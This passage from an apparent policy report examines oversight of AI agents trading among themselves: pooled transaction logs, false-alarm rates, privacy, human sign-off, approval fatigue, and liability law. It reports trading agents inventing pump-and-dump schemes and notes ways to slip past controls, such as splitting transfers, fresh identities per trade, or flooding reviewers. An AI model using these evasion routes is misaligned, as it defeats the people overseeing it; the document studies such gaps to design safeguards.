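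No single company can see such a circuit in its own records. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that some failures arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. They expect failures across whole populations of agents in open environments such as the public internet. Controls depend partly on standards for agent identity, which they still count as a gap.

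Somebody would therefore have to pool the logs, and a circuit of trades would appear complete only if every trade in it was logged. Suppose a measure covers 80 per cent of a web's transactions and the missing ones are spread at random. A circuit of five trades would then appear complete only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 50 per cent coverage, the figure would be 3 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and repeated trades would give analysts more chances to notice the circuit. Companies that deliberately kept trades out of the log would make circuits harder to detect, as would foreign partners, since an agent could deal with firms in several countries on the same day.

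Separate channels for agents could make transaction data easier to collect. If payment services handled agents' traffic separately from people's, as the 2025 paper suggests, the data could show how large volumes of agent activity affect the economy. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), summary statistics from agent identifiers would similarly show governments how much agents operate in high-risk settings. For this purpose, an identifier only needs to show that an agent took part, not which one.

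### What to count

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision. This figure is directly relevant to control because it measures how much money moves without a person's decision, but it depends on what counts as supervision. If a manager approves 2,000 payments with one click, a statistician could count them all as supervised or all as unsupervised. Transaction logs would need to record who approved each payment and, preferably, how long they looked at it.

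They also propose measuring AI's share of national output as a category separate from labour and capital. It is hard to divide the credit when people and AI systems produce something together. An engineer who checks an AI system's design may contribute almost nothing or may prevent a disaster, and the product's price is the same either way. Dividing the credit is even harder for their related measure, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, because a board may formally make every decision but always follow the software's advice.

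Trades between agents are easier to count, provided both sides carry identifiers, but the number of trades is a poor measure of harm. Two agents that adjust an electricity contract every second make 86,400 trades a day and may save households money, while a single purchase of farmland could matter more than all of those trades. The value of trades would be more informative than their frequency, and the growth of that value would be even more informative.

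The share of trade that never reaches a human buyer is the closest measure of what makes a production web dangerous. It also affects the reinvestment ratio R. Suppose a web turns each unit of resources into 1.5 units of output. If people receive a fifth of the output, 1.2 units remain for the next round and R is 1.2. If people receive nothing, R rises to 1.5. In this example, the web shrinks only if people receive more than a third of the output. A falling share for people would therefore suggest that the web serves them less and can grow faster.

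This share is also the hardest to measure. Steel may pass through ten companies before it reaches a household as part of a washing machine, and a new factory may serve people for decades even if no one buys anything from it this year. A country building railways could have the same figures as one building robots to build robots. Analysts would have to follow goods through many sales and wait to see where they ended up. The share would also look healthy during the early period of cheap goods, when stopping the web would be easiest.

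Economists already measure the shares of national output that go to labour and to consumer spending. Both have long been fairly stable in the United States, so a lasting fall in both would be noteworthy. A closed web would probably lower them, because it would pay few wages and put its output into new capacity. But a war or an investment boom could have a similar effect, and neither figure separates AI systems from other machines.

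The other measures are only proposals, and using them would require better records. Kulveit and colleagues describe their measures as metrics that researchers should develop. Analysts cannot count trades between agents consistently until companies share a way to identify agents. Total output cannot replace these measures because it could grow quickly even as people lose their influence.

Even good figures would not establish what level is too high. Kulveit and colleagues say research has yet to identify the thresholds beyond which people can no longer regain influence. Anyone who wants an indicator to trigger a pause in trading would have to choose its limit without knowing those thresholds.

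### The problem of false alarms

Instead of watching national totals, a regulator could search the pooled logs for suspicious transactions, but when harmful transactions are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose that agents make 10 million transactions a day, that 100 of them belong to a harmful pattern, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Each day it would flag 95 harmful transactions and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

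If each alarm takes an investigator ten minutes, the regulator would need about 2,100 investigators working eight hours a day. Nearly all the alarms would be false, and the investigators would probably begin to dismiss them. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 innocent transactions, a rate roughly a thousand times lower than one in 100.

Searching for patterns across transactions can do better because it combines weak evidence. Suppose that analysts can sort the same 10 million transactions into 100,000 groups of 100, and that the harmful ones form one of the groups. On average, the detector flags 95 transactions in the harmful group and one in each of the others. If the regulator investigates only groups with ten or more flags, it finds the harmful group practically every day. It also investigates a harmless group about once every four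 months, if the detector's mistakes are independent.

In reality the mistakes would not be independent. A lawful company with an unusual business would trigger the same rule repeatedly, so its whole group would be flagged. More importantly, the example assumes that analysts know which transactions belong together. Millions of transactions can be grouped in far too many ways to check them all, so analysts need a reason to choose particular groups, such as a common owner or a chain of sales that returns to where it started. Lasting identities matter most for this step. If the companies behind the 100 harmful transactions used a new identity for each one, every group would contain at most one of them, and grouping would no longer help analysts find them.

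Another problem with the figure of 95 per cent is that nobody has a record of a production web on which to test a detector, whereas banks can test fraud detectors on past frauds. Analysts could use simulated economies instead, but this would show only how well the detector finds the webs that its designers imagined.

Rarity is also mainly a problem at the start. A web that has grown to a tenth of all trade is easy to find, since it appears in any breakdown of sales by company. People would then dispute whether it does harm, and a more accurate detector cannot settle that.

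### Privacy and surveillance

A system that can track an order for ore can also track a person's agent as it books a doctor, joins a union or gives money to a political party. Chan and colleagues take this objection seriously in both papers. The 2024 paper notes that the times and details of an agent's activity can reveal its user even if the agent's identifier contains no name, and that an overreaching government could force AI companies to reveal users. Businesses might rank people by what their agents do and unfairly refuse to serve some of them. Advertisers and political campaigns could try to influence particular people through their agents. The 2025 paper adds that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and people with unusual ideas.

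One way to protect owners' privacy is to separate the credential from the name. In the system that Arbel and colleagues propose, the other party to a deal would see a valid company credential, and investigators could obtain the owner's name if they needed it. Payment cards already work this way in shops, since the bank knows who the customer is and reveals it only when legally compelled. This protects people well when the police investigate a single incident, but less well against a search for patterns, which requires everyone's records before anyone is under suspicion.

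Another response is to collect less information. The 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments, chiefly where AI systems make large financial transactions or contact people, and would still let agents without identifiers use services. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require wider registration, but they also describe a lighter version for high-risk fields such as finance and health care. Their proposal would add no checks for people who buy things for themselves.

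A search for production webs could be narrower still, because it concerns trade between companies. It could use company numbers rather than people's names and include household purchases only as a total. This would intrude on privacy much less than a system that recorded every agent, although small businesses and sole traders would remain exposed.

Arbel and colleagues offer a historical precedent for making AI agents visible to the law. They describe how states learned to govern people by naming and counting them, as when Spanish officials in the Philippines assigned surnames by province so that any clerk could tell where a person came from. But states also used such records to tax and conscript people, and a government could use records of agents' dealings in ways the system's designers never intended. The system would therefore need limits from the beginning on who may search the logs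 and for what purpose.

However, if the log includes only transfers above a certain size, companies can keep a large purchase out of it by splitting the purchase into many small ones. A web that grows as fast as the one in version 1d might also stay below the limit for much of the time when it would be cheap to stop.

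## Human sign-off on transfers of resources

Monitoring may reveal a harmful pattern of trade only after the goods and money have moved. Requiring human sign-off lets someone refuse a transfer beforehand. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes keeping markets where AI agents trade with one another separate from the ordinary financial system, and having people verify the agents' transactions before they affect anything outside those markets.

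A signature is a weak safeguard if nobody can question the payment, as at the banks in version 1c of Critch's story. A useful rule therefore has to specify who signs, which transfers need a signature, and what information the signer gets.

### What the rule has to settle

Payments are the easiest transfers to count, but there are too many for people to review. Land sales are fewer and often take weeks anyway, so one more signature would add little delay. Energy and computing power are supplied continuously, so nobody could approve every kilowatt-hour, but a person could approve a new factory's connection to the grid or a year's contract with a data centre. A sign-off requirement also has to cover sales of whole companies, because otherwise a firm that needs permission to buy farmland could buy a company that owns some.

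A rule requiring human sign-off could exempt transfers that are small or easy to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions that agents took through the AI company's public interface, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. However, nearly half of the sample was software work, and deleted code is easier to restore than a field that has been paved over.

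The choice of signer also matters. A company's manager understands its purchases but depends on the company for a salary. A bank officer sees payments from many companies but rarely knows what they are for. A public official can consider harm to outsiders but knows the least about the business.

Sign-off also depends on the information signers are shown. If they see only a price and a supplier, they can check for fraud and little else. To judge whether a purchase feeds a production web, they would need to know who owns the buyer, what similar purchases it has made recently and how the goods will likely be used. The agent requesting the purchase will often write the summary that signers see.

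A sign-off rule also needs a deadline for answering each request and a default for when no one answers in time. If unanswered requests are approved, an agent can get its way by sending more requests than people can read. If they are refused, the same flood of requests delays honest business, including the agent's own. Refusal is the safer default, but companies would press hard for approval.

### Approving a purchase or approving a budget

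A person can approve each transfer separately or approve a budget in advance and let an agent spend it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supports both. A "Cart Mandate" records the user's final approval of particular items. PayPal explains that the merchant also signs the cart to guarantee that it will fulfil the order. An "Intent Mandate" sets the conditions under which the agent may buy while the user is absent.

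The payment processor Worldline gives the example of a consumer who wants a limited-edition pair of sneakers as soon as they go on sale, if they cost less than €250. The consumer signs once, and the agent later creates the remaining mandates and completes the purchase. In version 0.2 of the AP2 protocol, according to the payments firm Eco, the user of an autonomous agent signs "open" mandates that list the permitted merchants and items. Either side in a dispute can use the resulting records as evidence.

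Payment law also recognises both kinds of approval. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, of 2015, allows a payer to consent to a single payment or to a series, and to withdraw consent to any remaining payments. American rules for consumer accounts require written authorisation for regular automatic payments, and the customer can stop one by telling the bank at least three business days ahead. Companies have less protection, because the American rules do not cover business accounts and a European business can agree with its bank to give up the right of withdrawal.

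These schemes and laws establish whether the payer agreed to a payment. They do not require anyone to consider its effect on other people, and when a payer approves a budget in advance, payments can easily go through without anyone doing so. Suppose the board of an automated steelmaker signs a mandate to buy whatever ore the mill needs, up to $50 million a quarter. Every order within that limit is then authorised, although no person has looked at it. The boards in Critch's account do nearly the same thing when they tell their software to act without them.

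A budget can still be a check if it is narrow and expires. The board could allow spending on ore but not land, and the budget could lapse each quarter unless a director renews it. The directors would then make only four decisions a year and have time to ask where the steel had gone. But if the company's software can renew the budget, transfers no longer need human approval.

### The number of reviewers

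Suppose that agents make 10 million transfers a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each. The reviews would take 20 million minutes a day, which would require about 41,700 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. If people reviewed only the largest 0.1 per cent, or 10,000 transfers, about 42 reviewers would be enough.

The saving is so large that almost any workable rule would require sign-off only for transfers above a certain limit. But companies can split their payments to stay under the limit, just as they could to stay out of a log. A company that wants to spend $10 million under a limit of $1 million can make eleven payments of about $909,000 each. This might be tedious for a person, but it is easy to automate.

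Banking law already addresses the same problem. For decades, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. If a bank knows that several transactions in one day are for the same person, it must count them as one. Splitting a transaction to avoid the report is a crime.

A sign-off rule could likewise add up transfers by owner, if officials can identify the owner behind each transfer. Suppose the 10 million daily transfers average $1,000, for a total of $10 billion, and an owner needs approval whenever its total spending passes another $1 million. Reviewers would then receive at most about 10,000 requests a day. Splitting payments would not raise this limit, because it depends on the total value of the transfers rather than their number.

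Two minutes is very little time to find out what a purchase is for. If each request got an hour, the same rule would need 1,250 reviewers, which is still few for a large economy. But the number would grow with the economy. If the value of trade rose by 20 per cent a round, the work would double in about four rounds, and the government would have to either keep hiring or raise the limit and let larger purchases through without review.

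Adding up transfers by owner also has gaps. A company can trade electricity or computing time for robots, and a rule that counts only money would not cover the exchange. More importantly, companies with different owners could each stay below the limit while together spending billions.

Tomašev and colleagues think human verification of important decisions is probably necessary but may not be enough, because a highly capable system might try to overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. They also write that human verification could become "practically infeasible" at high volumes. The figures above support this for a rule that covers every transfer. A rule based on totals looks more feasible, as long as unanswered requests do not count as approved.

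*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that agents could trade in a currency of their own, with some human oversight where it is exchanged for ordinary money. People would then have fewer transfers to review, because they could leave trades within that currency alone. This suits a market whose profits eventually go to people, but the companies in a production web could trade in their own currency indefinitely and seldom exchange it. The oversight would affect them only if they still needed ordinary money to buy land, energy and other essentials.

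### How carefully people check

The best recent evidence on human sign-off comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user to approve each command. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company reports that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests to run commands. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous command. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal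 rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a manager spending the company's money. Anthropic also published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, which lets its agent work longer without interruption. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

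A reviewer who misses most dangerous requests can sometimes still stop a long process. If a plan requires ten harmful transfers and each has a 13.6 per cent chance of refusal, the chance that all ten go through is about 23 per cent. If the chance of refusal is only 5 per cent, that rises to about 60 per cent. These figures assume that one refusal ends the plan. If the company may resubmit each refused request once to another reviewer, each transfer has about a 98 per cent chance of approval, even at the 13.6 per cent refusal rate. For one refusal to stop the plan, it would have to bind other reviewers, and preferably other companies that ask for the same thing.

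Anthropic's earlier study, from February 2026, found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that a person need not approve every action if they can step in when it matters. This is reasonable for code that a user can restore, but less reassuring for payments that settle in seconds, because a person may not have time to step in.

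People have made similar mistakes for decades with other kinds of software. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews experiments on "automation bias", the tendency to defer to an automated system. People fail to act because the system gave no alert, or they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Experts do this too, and neither training nor explicit instructions to verify the output eliminate it. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

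Green also surveyed 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, and an agency can technically comply with such a rule by having someone click a button. Fourteen emphasise the official's discretion to overrule the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely. Green concludes that people cannot reliably carry out the oversight described in any of these policies.

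People who do overrule an algorithm often make the decision worse. American judges frequently overrule recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the recommendations does not solve this problem, because explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of their screening tool's errors. Green's cases mostly concern predictions about individuals, and a large purchase may be easier to judge because the reviewer can ask for a contract or visit the site.

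Some changes might improve human review. Green cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. Reid and colleagues suggest a maximum workload for each reviewer, with agents slowing down when the queue grows too long. They also suggest slipping known bad requests into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. A regulator could use such a test to check whether reviewers really scrutinize requests, and could let a company's agents spend more only while its reviewers pass.

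Companies may prefer to automate the reviewer, and Anthropic's experiment is strong evidence for doing so when the task is to catch destructive commands. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check allowed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

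But the automated check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or contrary to what the user wants. A steelmaker's order for ore is none of these, even if the steel goes into robots that mine more ore. Using software to approve the order would also remove the person the rule was meant to keep in the process.

### Blame without control

Requiring a person to sign off also lets everyone else blame that person when something goes wrong. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man after facial recognition software falsely matched him. The companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and the companies had far more say than the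 detective in whether officers used it.

If a purchasing manager has to approve 300 orders in an eight-hour day, each gets 96 seconds, which is too little time to investigate it. A manager who refuses too many will probably lose the job. If an approved order later contributes to a disaster, the company can point to the manager's signature. The directors, who chose the software and set the workload, are then harder to hold to account than if no one had signed.

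Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, revoke its tool access and undo its pending actions. A sign-off rule could also protect signers from dismissal for refusing and require the directors to sign for the workload. These protections would let signers decide more freely but would not give them more information.

### When every transfer is harmless by itself

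Even a careful and independent signer may have no reason to refuse. Suppose a district needs half of its 100,000 hectares of farmland to feed itself, and automated companies buy the land in lots of 500 hectares. The first 100 sales leave enough land, but the 101st does not. That sale looks exactly like the others, so the official who signs it will see nothing wrong unless somebody has kept a running total of the land sold.

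Reid and colleagues call this "diffuse causation". Scrutinizing each sale more closely would not help, just as it would not help with the lawful trades of a production web. This is therefore a more basic objection to human sign-off than reviewer fatigue.

The most direct solution is to have people approve the total. An official could set a limit of 50,000 hectares for all automated companies combined, and software could enforce it on each sale. Anthropic's data provide weak evidence that people give more thought to decisions of this kind. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to run single commands. The comparison is loose, since users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different one.

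A limit on the total works best when people can measure the resource and roughly know its safe level, as with farmland or water. A limit on the share of business decisions that AI systems make is harder to set. The limit also has to apply to all companies jointly, since 200 companies that each stay within a limit of 500 hectares could together buy a whole district. Someone must then decide who gets the permitted land. Giving it to the first to apply favours the fastest companies, while a government auction favours the richest. Either method may favour the most automated companies, even if the total stays within the limit.

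A public body would have to set a joint limit, because no company can bind the others. Merger control already works this way in the United States, where companies planning a large merger must notify two federal agencies and usually wait 30 days. The merger can then go ahead unless the agencies object, in which case they generally have to persuade a court that it would harm competition. The loss of a district's farmland would not be grounds for blocking a merger, so a body that approved transfers would need a law that let it refuse one because of the combined total.

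Green instead proposes moving the decision to an earlier stage. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that any human oversight works. The public would also have to be able to review and approve the plan. For companies, this would mean approving the arrangement under which agents spend money, and officials could consider how many other companies already had one.

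There is little sign that governments want such powers. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), an American executive order of June 2026 expressly declines to authorise mandatory preclearance of new AI models. Approving ordinary business deals would be a much larger intervention than approving a few models a year. A public body's reviewers would also tire like any others, and the companies it supervised might capture it.

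A waiting period would be less work for reviewers than signing off on each transfer. If every large purchase of land or machinery took effect 30 days after registration, analysts could look for related purchases before any of them became final, and people nearby could object. But the transfers would go through by default, so the delay would be useful only if someone examined the register and had the power to extend the waiting period.

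A delay could also slow a web directly. Suppose a web grows by 20 per cent in each two-day round. After 32 days, or 16 rounds, it would be more than 18 times its original size. If each round also had to wait 30 days for a purchase to take effect, the web would complete only one round in those 32 days and grow by 20 per cent. Companies could recover much of the lost speed by registering purchases long before they needed them, so officials would have to limit how many purchases each company could have waiting at once. Companies would also have a strong reason to buy in countries without a waiting period.

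## Liability for harm from dealings between AI systems

Liability lets a deal go ahead but makes someone pay if it does harm. A company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful in every deal, including the millions that no official will see. A required signature or waiting period, by contrast, can stop a harmful deal only if somebody examines it in time. But liability deters companies only to the extent that victims could bring a strong case against them, and the victims of a production web would have a weak case.

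### Why negligence claims would usually fail

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused an injury for which courts award damages. If a town's wells ran dry after automated companies built mines, steelworks and robot factories around it, and the town sued the steelmaker, it would have to prove that the steelmaker's lack of reasonable care caused the wells to run dry.

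The steelmaker may not have been careless. It tested its steel, kept to its water permit and hired auditors to check its purchasing software. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 316* (2025), warned that courts may struggle with ideas such as foreseeability and blame when autonomous systems behave unpredictably. The steelmaker has an even stronger defense, because its software did just what its customers wanted.

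Causation is harder still. Courts normally ask whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's act. If rivals would have taken over 90 per cent of the steelmaker's orders, the wells would have run dry at almost the same time anyway. A high replacement rate therefore makes a web hard to stop and gives each company in it a defence. Many courts make an exception when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, and hold both fire-setters liable. The exception fits less well when no single company used enough water to empty the wells.

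Before the wells run dry, it is hard for residents to show an injury. They are paying less for cars and houses. Some have lost their jobs or been outbid for farmland, but courts do not normally award damages for losses from lawful competition.

The European Union considered making negligence claims easier. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under some conditions, presume causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission dropped the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission made the decision on 16 July 2025 and published it that October, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). Fault-based claims therefore remain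 a matter for each country's own law. The directive would have helped victims who lacked evidence of a fault, but it would not have helped the town, because there may have been no fault to prove.

### Fifty firms and a harm of 500

Suppose fifty firms can each gain 5 from a practice that causes 10 in harm per firm. If all of them adopt it, they gain 250 in total and cause 500 in harm, so the practice does more harm than good. Without liability, each firm adopts it anyway, because it keeps the gain while others bear the harm.

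If a court makes each participating firm pay an equal share of the harm, each firm owes 10. No firm would pay 10 to gain 5, so they all stop. Nobody has to prove which firm caused which part of the damage.

The equal share fails to deter the firms if victims recover less than half of the harm. If they recover 40 per cent because some never sue and others lack proof, each firm expects to pay 4 and keeps a profit of 1. To restore the full deterrent, a court would have to multiply the damages by 2.5.

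It also fails for a firm with assets of only 4 if the owners have already taken out the gain of 5, because the firm cannot lose more than it has. If the gain is still in the firm, a court can seize 9, and the owners would have done better to avoid the practice. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how quickly money leaves the firm. American law lets creditors undo some transfers that a debtor made to avoid paying them, but the creditors have to find the money first.

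The court must also know which firms took part. Suppose it knows only the total harm and divides the damages equally among all fifty firms in the industry. A firm that gives up the practice loses 5 and reduces the total harm by 10, but its own share of the damages falls by only a fiftieth of that, or 0.2, so it continues the practice.

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem for teams in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If nobody can observe each member's effort and the team divides exactly what it produces, no way of dividing it gives every member a full reason to work. The team needs an outsider who can keep the difference when the members are paid less than they produce. The equivalent for the fifty firms is to charge each one the whole 500. A firm that stops then cuts its bill by 10, which is more than the 5 it gives up. The government would have to keep most of the money,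 because the fifty payments would add up to 25,000.

Such a penalty would be harsh on firms that had never used the practice, and it works only on firms rich enough to pay it. Suppose each firm has assets of 100. Once ten other firms are using the practice, the harm is already 100, and an eleventh firm will lose everything whether it joins them or not, so it has no reason to give up the 5 it would gain by joining. The penalty can keep a practice from starting, but it does little to stop one that is already common.

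### Strict liability and the new European rules

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, though the victim still has to prove the harm and its cause. This mainly changes how much companies do. A mine that uses the cleanest machinery available may owe nothing in negligence, however much water it pumps, but under strict liability it owes more for each extra well it empties. Strict liability therefore suits a production web, whose harm would come more from how much it does than from carelessness.

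The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, is the most important current example. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states must adapt their national laws by 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither directive, because the old one covers only products from before that date. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date.

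The new directive counts software as a product, but exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. A claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to learn after its sale and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. A purchasing agent that becomes dangerous only when it deals with another company's agent could therefore count as defective.

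Claimants also get help with proof. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

The town would still gain very little. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. A farmer could not recover the value of a field used only for business. The steel was also not defective. The directive covers harm caused by defects in products, so it would mostly not apply to a web that used up the drinking water while making excellent products.

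Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries may remove this defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest. This choice will matter for AI agents, because people may discover some dangerous combinations only after the agents have interacted.

### Companies that pay for what their agents do

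An employer usually pays for harm that an employee does in the course of the job. The victim has to show that the employee committed a wrong and that it was connected with the work. Having to pay gives the employer a reason to choose employees well and supervise them. If an AI agent took the employee's place, the company that used it would pay in the same way.

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend itself by asserting that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The sponsor of the bill that created this rule called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

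Under this rule, defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that others were at fault. In the fifty-firm example, a firm that could no longer blame its software could still blame the other forty-nine firms. The rule therefore suits cases where one company's agent injures someone, but is much less useful for harm spread across a market.

Arbel and colleagues give several reasons why liability for the principal is not enough. The principal may be dead, bankrupt, abroad or impossible to find. Even a careful and solvent principal can be surprised by what its agent does. They cite research in which AI agents trained to trade shares developed pump-and-dump schemes, pushing up a share's price before selling it, although nobody had asked them to. Supervising every decision would prevent more of these surprises, but it would use up most of the savings from having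 an agent.

Contract law is more developed. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person knew of it. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on such a contract in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's currency exchange, B2C2's program sold ether to other users at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract with B2C2. Quoine had argued that the trades were made by mistake and that B2C2 took advantage of this. The majority judged that argument by what B2C2's programmer knew or believed, chiefly when he wrote the program, and found that he had not meant to exploit anyone's error.

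The programs in that case followed fixed rules, so the programmer's knowledge was a reasonable guide to them. It would be a much poorer guide to an agent that works out its own strategy during a negotiation. In any case, contract law protects the two parties to a deal. A court that enforced every contract between the mine, the steelmaker and the robot factory would keep the process running. The town signed none of those contracts, so it would have no claim under them.

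### Dividing the bill among many firms

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full damages from any one of the companies liable for the same harm, even if some of the others are bankrupt or have disappeared. The company that pays can then try to recover the others' shares.

In the fifty-firm example, suppose half the firms have assets of 4 and the rest are rich. If every firm owes only its own 10, the victims collect 250 from the rich firms and 100 from the poor ones, which leaves them 150 short. Under joint and several liability, the rich firms also cover the shortfall, so they pay 16 each and the victims recover everything.

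This gives rich firms a strong reason to stop and perhaps to check whom they deal with. But each poor firm still gains 5 and loses 4. If only the rich firms stop, the twenty-five poor firms still cause 250 in harm and can pay only 100 of it. A rich firm that leaves a harmful market may also sell its business there to a poor one, which would make matters worse.

The European Union's directive provides for joint and several liability, and a company cannot reduce what it owes a victim because a third party contributed to the harm. However, the rule applies only to companies that are each liable in their own right, so it does not help when fifty careful companies each sold a sound product. The directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to recover money from a small software firm whose component was defective, which protects start-ups but gives them less reason to be careful.

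Market-share liability deals with a different gap in the evidence. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had developed tumours after her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy. Some 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

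This saves the victim from naming the company that did the harm, but she must still show that the product harmed her. If the fifty firms are of equal size, each still pays 10. It works less well for a production web, because the makers of DES sold the same product, whereas a web includes mines, steelworks, software suppliers and landowners. A court could measure each company's share by sales, water or land, and each measure would produce a different bill. Market share also doesn't reflect how careful a company is, so a steelmaker that recycles all its water would pay as much as a wasteful rival of the same size, unless it could prove that it had done no harm.

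Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents more like a corporation, because the law already holds a company responsible as a whole without dividing the blame among its employees. If the fifty firms were one company, it would gain 250 and owe 500, so it would stop. But unlike a corporation, a web of buyers and sellers has no common bank account or board. A court would also have to decide which firms belong to the web. The steelmaker may supply a hospital as well as a robot factory, and the hospital's builder buys from the same mine.

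### Companies that cannot pay

The firm with assets of 4 is "judgment-proof", meaning that it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such a party has too little reason to take care and too much reason to engage in risky activities. It also has little reason to buy insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay.

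A company can create this condition deliberately. Suppose a firm with assets of 1,000 moves the harmful practice into a subsidiary with assets of 4. The parent receives the gain as dividends and risks only the 4 if the courts respect the separation. Courts sometimes make the parent pay, especially if it gave the subsidiary too little capital, but they decide case by case, after the harm has occurred. If software can set up a new company in minutes, there will be many more such cases.

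If compulsory insurance makes the firm with assets of 4 cover the full 10, an insurer who knows about the practice will charge about 10, and the practice will no longer be profitable. Tomašev and colleagues propose premiums that vary with an agent's role and tasks. They also expect insurers to turn away agents without adequate controls, so insurers would do some of a regulator's work with their own money at risk.

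How much liability deters insured firms depends on what their insurers can observe. Suppose half of the fifty firms use the practice and the insurer cannot tell which. It has to charge every firm about 5. A firm that stops still pays about 5 and loses its gain, so insurance removes most of the deterrent, though it ensures that victims get paid. To tell the firms apart, insurers would need the same transaction records as investigators, with agents reliably tied to their owners.

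Insurance also relies on losses being largely independent. A car insurer can pay for this year's accidents because most of its customers have none. A production web might harm people through thousands of insured companies in the same year, and the insurers themselves could be unable to pay. The American Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear power, is a partial precedent for sharing large losses. Operators of large reactors must buy private insurance, and if an accident at any reactor costs more than that insurance covers, all of them contribute up to a limit. But the government knows where every reactor is, while AI systems can be copied quickly and may be hard to locate.

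A company could instead post a bond before its agents take on risky work. A firm with assets of 4 would have to borrow to post a bond of 10, and a careful lender would ask what its agents do. Tomašev and colleagues propose holding the bond in escrow and releasing it automatically to the victim or an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer verifies malicious or negligent conduct.

That condition has the same weakness as negligence law, because a web's lawful trades may involve neither malice nor carelessness. Forfeiture of the bond could instead depend on a measured outcome, such as the water level in the town's wells. Nobody would then have to prove fault, but careful firms would lose their money along with the others, as in Holmström's teams.

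Someone must also be able to enforce the bond requirement. Reid and colleagues distinguish shared environments in which several organisations agree on rules from open ones with no central authority. The operator of a marketplace for agents can refuse entry to anyone without a bond, but nobody controls entry to the public internet, so agents that cannot afford the bond may end up trading there.

### Making the AI-run company pay

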